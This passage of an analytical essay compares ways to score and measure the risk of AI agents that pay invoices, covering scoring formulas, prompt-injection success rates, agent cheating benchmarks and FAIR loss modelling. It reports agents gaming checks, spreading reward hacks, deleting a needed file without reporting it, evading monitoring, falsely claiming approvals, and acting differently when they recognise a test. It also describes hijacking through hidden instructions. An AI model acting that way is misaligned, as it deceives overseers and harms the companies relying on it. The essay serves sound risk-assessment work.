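Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns this into a rule. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers hijacked payments as well as stolen data.

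The rule deals with the interaction better than a sum does, but it can't rank two agents that both break it. Agents that follow it can also cause losses. For example, an agent that reads untrusted web pages and orders office supplies, but can't access anything private or sensitive, has only two of the properties. A hidden instruction could still make it order from the attacker. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes.

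### The Cloud Security Alliance formula

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four ratings:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Autonomy means the same as before, and permission is close to authority. Impact is the most harm a single incident could plausibly cause. The product of the four scores puts the system in a low, medium or high tier, and a higher tier calls for more of the roughly 240 safeguards in the organisation's catalogue.

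The published numbers are inconsistent. The web version of the paper mentions a five-point scale but prints a three-point one, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and gives no numerical boundaries between the risk tiers. Its example of a high-risk agent, which can change access policies in a live system, is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. These ratings multiply to 54, but the printed score is 48, which no four ratings from 1 to 3 can produce. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a secondary account, uses a scale from 1 to 4 and classifies scores of 1 to 6 as low, 7 to 24 as medium and 25 or more as high.

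On that version, a fully autonomous agent with the lowest rating on everything else scores 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, which is low. An agent that needs approval for every action but is rated 3 on everything else scores 3 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is high. This order is defensible because the autonomous agent can't do much harm and people sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

The formula is less convincing as a measure of how much risk changes. Suppose the invoice agent scores 27 while the clerk approves its payments. Raising its autonomy from 1 to 2 doubles the score to 54, and full autonomy, which removes the clerk, takes it to 108. These increases come from multiplying by autonomy, not from observed losses. Removing the clerk quadruples the score regardless of how many wrong payments the clerk was catching. But if the clerk caught nine in ten, ten times as many would now get through, and if the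 clerk caught one in ten, only about 11% more would.

The tier doesn't change, because the agent was already in the high tier at 27. The company would get the same list of safeguards before and after it removed the clerk. The same applies to any agent whose other three ratings multiply to 25 or more. The minimal agent stays in the low tier at every level of autonomy.

The ratings also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the worst plausible harm given the agent's permissions and autonomy, so wider permissions can raise two of the ratings at once. None of the four directly measures whether the agent reads untrusted content, although that is one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta.

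The organisation is a not-for-profit, but people with related business interests have ties to its work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) advertised the formula's launch at a conference run by Cyera, which sells data security software. The conference's chair, Pete Chronis, also co-chairs the council that developed the formula. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* describes a separate AI rating system that relies on outside evaluators, including Deloitte Italy. These business ties are a reason to want outside evidence about the formula, though they don't show that it is wrong.

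### The objection to multiplying ranks

Ratings from 1 to 4 put agents in order, but a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much of anything as a rating of 2. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the grids that companies use to combine such ratings for likelihood and severity. He showed that these grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. They can also lead to worse decisions than random choice when frequent losses tend to be small and rare ones large, as is common in security.

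Multiplied scores for agents can fail in the same way. Suppose autonomy ratings of 1 to 4 correspond to one to four wrong payments a year, and impact ratings of 1 to 4 correspond to average losses of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. Two agents are both rated 1 for criticality and permission.

| | Autonomy | Impact | Score | Tier | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium | 4 × $10,000 = $40,000 |
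| Agent B | 2 | 3 | 6 | Low | 2 × $100,000 = $200,000 |

Agent B is in the lower tier but loses five times as much. Different numbers would give a different result. If each step on every rating multiplied the expected loss by ten, the company should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. It can't choose the right operation without loss data showing how much each step changes the expected loss.

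Defenders of these scores could reply that they only sort deployments for review. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presented its formula as a way to apply "proportionate controls and oversight", which requires much less precision than estimating losses. A tool that suggests marketing copy and an agent that can change access policies belong in different tiers on almost any scale. The Cloud Security Alliance also advises companies to keep the four separate ratings, because two systems with the same total can have different weaknesses.

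This is a good defence of using rough tiers to decide which agents to look at first, but it is weaker for cases like agent B, since a company may fast-track approval of systems with low scores. It also doesn't cover everything the Cloud Security Alliance says about the formula. The paper argues that, because the model multiplies, small improvements to permissions or autonomy guardrails can "materially compress total vendor risk". Such improvements do reduce the score, but evidence about actual losses is needed to tell whether losses fall by a similar proportion.

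### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, scores single vulnerabilities instead of whole agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the vulnerability's CVSS score, the 0 to 10 severity rating that turned out to be a weak guide to which flaws attackers exploit. An assessor then rates ten features of the agent, including autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to fill:

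uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if neither is true. The assessor adds the uplift to the CVSS score and multiplies the sum by a number from 0.67 for strong safeguards to 1 for weak or no safeguards.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which starts to give inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and the severity from low to high.

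Raising the autonomy rating from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points to the score of this minor vulnerability, but only 0.06 points to one with a CVSS score of 9.4, which is already close to the maximum of 10. The multiplied formula instead adds more points when an agent's other ratings are high. Going from the lowest to the highest autonomy rating adds 3 points for the minimal agent and 81 points for the agent rated 3 on everything else.

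The two could still be compatible if a point near 10 on the AIVSS scale represents far more risk than a point near 2. OWASP warns that equal differences in score don't mean equal differences in harm or financial loss. It tells users not to average scores, and to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent. This is good advice, but the formula itself adds ten ratings with equal weight, and those ratings have the same problem.

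The uplift can also make it harder to tell vulnerabilities apart. Of OWASP's ten examples, CVSS rates three as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. A company that follows the advice about bands would learn less about which vulnerabilities to fix first than it would from CVSS alone. Scores in real cases may be more spread out, because the examples all assume a working exploit and no effective safeguards.

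OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and treats the results as a form of external validation for its scoring formula. The contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, but OWASP's example of this risk has the lowest score of the ten examples. They ranked cascading failures, in which one agent's errors spread to others, near the bottom, but the example of that risk scores 9.4. Each example covers only one scenario, so these mismatches don't refute the formula, but they do little to validate it. The survey also collected opinions rather than data on losses.

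AIVSS also has a commercial connection. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) describes the March 2026 version as a joint publication with AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents.

### Adversa's AI Risk Quadrant

Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, rates whole products. Its AI Risk Quadrant rates attack surface (A) and "blast radius" (B) from 1 to 10, and defences (D) from 0 to 15. Blast radius is how much damage a hijacked agent could do. An AI pipeline gathers public evidence and assigns the ratings, and people review the results it flags.

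In June 2026, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov published ratings for 100 agents in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*. They found that 40% had a large attack surface and weak defences, while only 11% had a large attack surface and strong defences. Another 33% had a small attack surface and strong defences, and the remaining 16% had a small one and weak defences.

Adversa AI also combines the ratings into one score:

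score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A higher score is better. The score is supposed to measure the "risk appetite" an agent supports, which is roughly how much capability a company can adopt given the agent's defences. Because the formula multiplies by B, an agent that can do more damage gets a better score.

This means that reducing the damage an agent could do can worsen its risk label. For example, a poorly defended agent with an attack surface of 6, defences of 3 and a blast radius of 8 scores 5.5, which Adversa AI labels "low risk". Halving the blast radius to 4, with nothing else changed, lowers the score to 2.8, which is labelled "critical risk".

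The score also barely changes when human approval is removed. Suppose the invoice agent has an attack surface of 6, a blast radius of 5 and defences of 7, for a score of 5.00. Removing all approvals could lower its defences to 5, while full autonomy would raise its blast radius to 5.75. These two effects nearly cancel out, giving a new score of 4.85, so the score doesn't measure expected loss.

The separate ratings are more useful, and Adversa AI makes some allowance for dangerous combinations by giving any agent with the lethal trifecta an attack surface rating of at least 4.8. But the boundary for a large attack surface is 5, so an agent with the trifecta and weak defences can still be placed in the quadrant described as the "lowest risk posture". Neelou and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 100 agents had the trifecta, so its presence does little to distinguish them.

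Some of the report's findings follow partly from its scoring rules. Neelou and colleagues found that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But raters score blast radius partly on code execution and access to files and networks, so a strong relationship was to be expected. Similarly, their estimate that sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 comes from comparing ratings, not incidents.

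### Checks against incidents

No published study appears to have back-tested any of the three schemes, which would mean scoring a few hundred deployments, waiting a year and checking whether those with worse scores lost more. The evidence for them consists of reasoning, worked examples, comparisons with other frameworks and, for AIVSS, the survey. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong safeguards as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and hopes to calibrate it with data from users. Iyer and Babu compared their counts with outcomes only in simulations, and they say the most important gap is the lack of testing on independent benchmarks.

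Adversa AI uses incidents as an input to its ratings. A documented real-world incident or a serious published vulnerability can add up to two points to one of the ten factors in an agent's attack surface. The ratings will therefore agree to some extent with the incidents used to set them, so a fair test has to use incidents that happened after the ratings were made.

Even a back-test of capability scores against later incidents would need care. Neelou and colleagues warn that agents with more known vulnerabilities have often just had more scrutiny. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that the number of security advisories about agents seems to depend on adoption and community activity as well as autonomy. If popular agents also have more tools and permissions, popularity could distort the back-test just as company size distorts comparisons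 of breaches.

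## Experiments on how failure grows with attempts, tools and task length

Experiments can measure how often an agent makes a mistake such as paying the wrong invoice, which a list of its tools doesn't show. Researchers can run the same agent thousands of times, attack it deliberately and change one feature while keeping the rest fixed, which few companies would try with live payments.

Shi, Du and colleagues argue in *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. Their proof uses the halting problem, which no program can solve because none can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Someone could build an agent that deletes its files only if another program stops, so a perfect safety checker for agents would also solve the halting problem.

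The proof rules out a checker that is right about every agent and every input. Estimating how often one agent fails on a sample of invoices doesn't require such a checker, just as an insurer doesn't need to know which houses will burn down. The objection is stronger for attacks, because an attacker will look for an input that the sample missed.

### Repeated attacks

Suppose that each malicious email has a 1% chance of hijacking the invoice agent, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

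1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, because the same agent's rate is 1% or 63% depending on how many times the attacker tries.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Nearly all agents broke most of the targeted rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not much more robust. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of the organisers, Zou (2025) adds that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so companies that use different models may still be vulnerable to the same attack.

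Failure rates measured at several numbers of attempts are more useful than a pooled rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates for a strong-attack benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The last column shows the rates expected if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
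|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Assuming that attempts are independent works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100. The figures imply that among the targets that survived the first ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time, because the easy targets had already been compromised. Anyone who saw only the result for 100 attempts and assumed independence would infer a success rate of 1% per attempt, about a fifth of the measured rate.

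Differences between targets are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose again that attacks succeed 1% of the time on average, but that half of all agents are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. After 100 attempts on each agent, an attacker has hijacked about 43% of them, compared with 63% if all were equally vulnerable. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one agent in ten and the rest are immune, the attacker hijacks about 10%. A company that knows only the average success rate per attempt can't tell which of the three cases it is in.

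Attackers who learn push the figure in the opposite direction. Studying each failure may help them improve with every attempt, whereas they would gain little from sending the same email another 99 times. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) gives an example from Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Auto Mode became the default in August 2026. An outside company commissioned by Anthropic tested its resistance to prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular agent, and it worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

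Chance can't explain that gap. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence. Repeats of one scenario don't add much information, so 72 is arguably a better sample size, which raises the limit to about 4%, still far below 60%. The commissioned test measured the success of a fixed set of attacks that didn't include Rehberger's. A risk model for the invoice agent probably needs both a low success rate for mass emails, which arrive often, and a much higher one for the rare attacker who has studied the company's agent.

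Attackers also differ a lot in skill. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the least robust. The overall rate is close to the one in 30 from the 2025 competition, but the models, targets and participants had all changed, so the similar rates don't show that models have stopped improving.

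Tests that keep the benchmark fixed do show improvement. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested, so a company worried about employees misusing an agent would judge it less favorably than one worried about outside attackers.

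Zero in 129 is a very good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of the web pages that agents visit. The 2.0% after 15 attempts cannot be compared with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten, because the two figures appear to come from different benchmarks.

Comparing developers is even harder. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what developers published around the release of Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent, several at more than one number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of agent, and Google gave no results for prompt injection. A company couldn't have ranked these models from the published figures.

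### Changing tools, access and approval

The finance director's question concerns a change to one agent, so the most relevant experiments change one feature of an agent and keep the rest the same. These are less common than comparisons of models. In simulations, Iyer and Babu varied which tools the agent could see and found that removing 90% of the risky ones could leave every attack working.

The interface can matter as much as the model. SuperAlign, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked as a coding agent. When it operated a desktop computer, attacks succeeded about 18% of the time on the first attempt and nearly 80% of the time within 200 attempts. The attacks and scenarios also differed, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. But a company that assumed the coding result also applied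 to desktop use would badly underestimate the risk.

The cleanest experiments on access are in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, and varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

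In Vaid's experiments, read access to a shared work record changed agents' behavior far more than one would guess from the permission itself. Most of the capability scores described earlier would count this access as low risk or ignore it. The effect also persisted. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

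Some of the experiments are relevant to approval, although the reviewer was an AI system rather than a person. In one set, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had actually rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents went on to cheat. If invoice agents behave similarly, a clerk who rejects a split payment stops that payment, but other agents could learn the trick from the record of it.

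Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This spread affects how much losses vary as well as their average. If each of the 256 agents had an independent 2% chance of cheating, about five would cheat, and it would be very rare for more than 15 to do so. When cheating spreads, one company could have no cases in a year while another has dozens at once, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

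None of these experiments compares results with and without a human approver. A company can approximate this comparison at little cost by adding fake bad invoices to the clerk's queue and counting how many the clerk rejects. It can then estimate what share of bad invoices the clerk misses, which it can't learn from the record of real rejections. If the clerk rejects 45 of 50 fakes, and the fakes resemble real errors, the clerk is catching about nine bad payments in ten. The fakes would have to include some well-disguised fraud, since a clerk who notices a duplicate invoice may not notice a changed bank account.

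### Mistakes and the length of a task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

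A horizon gives the failure rate at one length only. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get the others in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his constant-hazard model, the agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of the task, however long it has been working. Success then decays like a radioactive material, with the time horizon as its half-life:

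probability of success = 2^(−task length ÷ time horizon)

| Length of task | Failure rate with a 1-hour horizon | Failure rate with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2.7 hours | 85% | 6.7% |
| 27 hours | almost 100% | 50% |

An agent with the longer horizon is much better at any given task. But suppose a company that used to delegate six-minute tasks switches to the better agent and delegates 2.7-hour tasks. The agent still fails on 6.7% of them. The company benefits by getting 27 times as much work done per failure, but each failure may now spoil a morning's work or pass unnoticed through many more steps. If the number of tasks stays the same and each failure costs more, expected losses rise even though the agent has improved.

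The model can also be used to estimate how much work checking saves. For example, a company might give an agent with a 27-hour horizon a job that would take a person 27 hours. If someone checks only the finished job, and the agent starts again after each failure, it needs two attempts on average, or 54 hours' worth of work. If someone checks each hour's worth and catches every error, the agent repeats only the failed hours, and the total falls to about 27.7. The agent makes errors at the same hourly rate, but the company finds them before they spoil later work. For an agent that makes payments, an early check can also stop an error that the company couldn't reverse later.

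The constant-hazard model doesn't fit METR's data exactly. It implies that an agent's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR study that introduced time horizons, found that it was only about a fifth. Agents therefore failed short tasks more often than the model predicts. The discrepancy is modest for tasks of several hours but larger for the short, repetitive jobs that companies most want to automate.

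Suppose an invoice takes a clerk three minutes and the agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The constant-hazard model predicts that the agent will mishandle about 13 of every 10,000 invoices. METR instead fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of task length. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, this curve predicts about 44. The finance director needs this error rate, and the two estimates of it differ by more than a factor of three even though both curves have the same 27-hour horizon. Both also extrapolate from software tasks to accounts payable. The company would get a better estimate by running the agent on a few thousand old invoices for which it already knows the right answers.

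The shortfall on short tasks probably has the same cause as the flattening of the attack curve. Tasks of equal length aren't equally hard, and an agent will fail some almost at once. If it gets past the early obstacles, the task is probably one it can handle. A mixture of easy and hard tasks therefore produces a hazard that falls over time, even if the hazard within each task is constant.

A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee more consistent behavior. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends test scores as one input to premiums. It concludes that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, meaning their consistency, robustness and predictability. The Princeton University researchers found the same gap in models released up to late 2025. This is compatible with METR's results, because an agent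 can learn to complete much harder tasks without becoming more likely to give the same answer twice.

Whether an agent's errors are random or systematic affects losses. Imagine two agents that each mishandle 1% of invoices. The first makes its errors at random, while the second gets every invoice from one supplier wrong and all the others right. Running the first agent twice and comparing the answers would expose most of its errors, but the second would give the same wrong answer both times. The second agent might send a year of payments to the wrong account, though once the company notices, it can stop the errors by passing that supplier's invoices to a clerk. Neither a single failure rate nor a time horizon can distinguish between the two agents.

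Some apparent successes are also false. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of a METR report, states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. If a company's automatic checks accepted the cheating runs, an agent that appeared to complete half of these tasks would have properly completed at most 42% of them.

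### Cheating on the same scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker is the widest comparison of how often agents cheat. It tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

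In December 2026, the share of runs in which a model cheated varied widely across 20 models, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from the same developer also differed a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

The models all faced the same scenarios, so differences in assigned autonomy can't explain why the highest failure rate was nearly 80 times the lowest. An autonomy level alone therefore can't determine a failure rate. The Cloud Security Alliance's formula would give the same score if a company replaced Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash and left every permission and approval rule unchanged.

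An insurer might still treat autonomy as a multiplier, taking a base rate for each model and, say, doubling it when the company removes approval. This is reasonable, but it assumes that removing approval has the same proportional effect on every model. A model that cheats openly may become far more dangerous without a reviewer, while one that cheats in ways the reviewer never noticed would cause about as many losses as before. Testing the assumption would require comparing several models, each with and without approval. Gray Swan's comparison varies only one of these two factors.

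Even one model's rate depends on the mix of scenarios tested. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles that scenario should expect 20%, and most others close to zero.

Other tests also show that cheating is common, but the rates differ. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Measured rates also depend on how well researchers detect cheating. NIST, which reviewed old test transcripts for cheating, warns that its tool may have missed cases and that its counts are not absolute claims about any model.

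Fewer studies report rates from real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%, possibly with some overlap. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely reported that a reviewing agent had approved it. These rates fall within Gray Swan's range, but almost any rate would, so the agreement is a weak check. A proper check would measure whether the models that cheat more in tests also cheat more at work.

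### From a test failure to a loss

Researchers choose test scenarios in which something can go wrong, but much of an agent's real work involves no attack and no opportunity to cheat. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of test runs, but only one real task in 100 offers a comparable opportunity. The rate over all tasks would be 0.08%. Researchers can measure the 8% fairly precisely, but the one in 100 is usually a guess, and it affects the answer just as much. For attacks, the equivalent unknown is how many people will try and how hard. A red-teaming contest can't measure this, because the organisers recruit the attackers and pay them prizes.

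Test failure rates can also be too high for customers when the tests leave out safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it applies in production, which is sensible for studying the model but overstates the exposure of customers who have those protections. VentureBeat reported a hijacking rate of 31% for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. The correction differs for every company, because a payment limit, a bank's fraud check or a supplier who phones about a missing payment may stop a failure from becoming a loss, and a test of the model includes none of these.

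Models that recognise tests create a problem of unknown size. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's behavioral audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behavior.

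If a model misbehaves in 4% of test runs, but recognises 43% of the runs as tests and behaves perfectly in all of those, its rate in the other runs is about 7%. The test would then understate the real risk by a bit under half. However, a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse than usual. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* shows that what looks like a test can involve real systems, so such a model could do actual damage. Without an estimate of whether recognising a test raises or lowers the rate of misbehaviour, an analyst can't correct the measured rate and can only widen the range around it.

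Even a failure rate that carried over perfectly to real work wouldn't measure how much money the failures lose. Gray Swan's scoring counts deleting a file that another team needed as one instance of cheating, whether the file takes five minutes to restore or its loss delays a product by a month. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, rates about 79% of them as negligible or minor, meaning no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as severe. The reports come from people who chose to post a complaint, and an AI classifier assigned the ratings, so these shares aren't a loss distribution. But they suggest that multiplying a cheating rate by the cost of a serious incident would greatly overstate expected losses.

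## FAIR and other loss models tested against real cyber losses

FAIR combines the success rate of attacks with the number of attacks a company will face and the cost of each successful one. Experiments leave out the last two. The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technology standards, maintains the method in two documents. Its *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* (2021) defines the factors, and its *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* (2021) explains how to estimate them.

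### From fraud attempts to annual losses

A FAIR analysis starts with one specific way of losing money. Suppose a company with no AI agents is worried about emails in which a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks the accounts staff to change the supplier's bank details. Each attempt is a threat event. It becomes a loss event if the company pays the fraudster. Susceptibility, which the standard also calls vulnerability, is the probability that this happens:

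loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

If 20 such emails arrive each year and 2% of them succeed, the company should expect 0.4 losses a year, or two every five years.

Loss magnitude has two parts. Primary loss is the direct cost, such as the stolen money and the staff time spent on recovery. Secondary loss comes from the reactions of outsiders, such as customers who leave or regulators who impose fines. Only some loss events provoke such reactions, so the average cost is:

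average loss magnitude = primary loss + (chance of secondary loss × secondary loss)

Suppose the primary loss is $60,000, and the real supplier has a 10% chance of suing over the missing payment, which would cost another $100,000. The average loss is then $70,000, and the expected annual loss is 0.4 × $70,000 = $28,000.

In practice the analyst doesn't know any of these numbers exactly, so FAIR uses ranges. For each factor, the analyst gives a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the minimum and a 5% chance that it lies above the maximum. The analyst also chooses the shape of the distribution. A computer then simulates one year at a time:

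1. It draws a number of fraud emails from the first range, say 30, and a susceptibility from the second, say 3%. Together these imply 0.9 losses a year.
2. It draws the actual number of losses for this simulated year from a distribution with that average. Suppose it draws two.
3. It draws a primary cost for each loss, say $40,000 and $90,000, and decides at random whether each one leads to a secondary loss. Suppose the second does, at a cost of $30,000.
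4. It adds up the costs, here $160,000, and starts again with new draws.

After thousands of simulated years, the analyst counts how many exceeded each amount. The result is a loss exceedance curve. For the simpler version of the example, with single numbers instead of ranges and with losses that arrive independently, the curve can be calculated exactly:

| Annual loss | Chance of losing more than this |
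|---|---|
| $0 | 33% |
| $100,000 | 8.8% |
| $150,000 | 4.5% |
| $200,000 | 1.3% |

The company loses nothing in two years out of three, which the average of $28,000 doesn't show.

### The formula and its inputs

The formula for loss event frequency is true by definition, because FAIR defines susceptibility as the share of threat events that become losses. It therefore can't forecast loss events without forecasts of threat event frequency and susceptibility. If the true susceptibility in the example is 8% instead of 2%, the expected annual loss is $112,000 instead of $28,000, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

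Some parts of FAIR go beyond definitions and can be wrong. The standard assumes that the factors are independent, but it also states that attackers are more likely to act against a target that looks easy. Suppose an analyst thinks a target is equally likely to face 10 attempts a year with a 1% success rate or 30 attempts with a 5% success rate. The average is 0.8 losses a year. If the analyst draws the number of attempts and the success rate independently, the average is 20 × 3% = 0.6, a quarter too low.

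FAIR offers a way to derive susceptibility when there are no data on successful attacks. The analyst places the attackers' capability and the company's defences on the same percentile scale, then calculates how often the attackers exceed the defences. If the attackers are spread evenly between the 40th and 90th percentiles and the defences resist anyone up to the 80th, one attack in five succeeds. But nobody has ranked fraudsters by capability, so it is hard to see how anyone could check the figure of 80. The Open Group acknowledges that the strength of security controls has no scale as well defined as the one for the strength of a rope. It sensibly tells analysts to estimate at the highest level for which they have good data. A company with ten years of fraud records should therefore start from its own loss frequency instead of estimating attackers' percentiles.

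Unlike attack-surface metrics, FAIR can put a dollar value on a change. To estimate the value of phoning suppliers before changing their bank details, an analyst lowers the susceptibility and reruns the simulation. However, the result depends on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that the calls stop nine frauds in ten, the expected loss falls by 90%, regardless of how many the calls would actually stop.

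### Calibrated experts

Much depends on whether experts can give good ranges. An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The Open Group describes calibration as a skill people can learn, and recommends starting with an absurdly wide range and narrowing it. For example, an analyst might first put the wingspan of a Boeing 787 between 10 and 300 feet.

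Breaking a question into parts can also help. Someone who knows little about Shakespeare might guess that he wrote for 10 to 30 years and produced one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. Someone who owns the complete works might say 20 to 40. Both ranges contain the usual count, but the second is much more useful.

The analyst then imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 on a wheel spin with a 90% chance of winning. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

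This exercise checks only that the range matches the analyst's beliefs, so an overconfident analyst will still bet on a range that is far too narrow. The standard credits many of its ideas on calibration to Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, but gives no data in its calibration section on how much training helps. Even if training works well on general knowledge, it may not carry over to security. An analyst who guesses a wingspan can look up the answer immediately and learn from any mistake, whereas a forecast of one fraud in ten years provides almost no feedback.

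Companies could measure calibration themselves by keeping their old ranges and checking them against what happened, but they would need many ranges. An analyst whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. With 100 ranges, the difference between 70% and 90% would be obvious.

### Recorded losses

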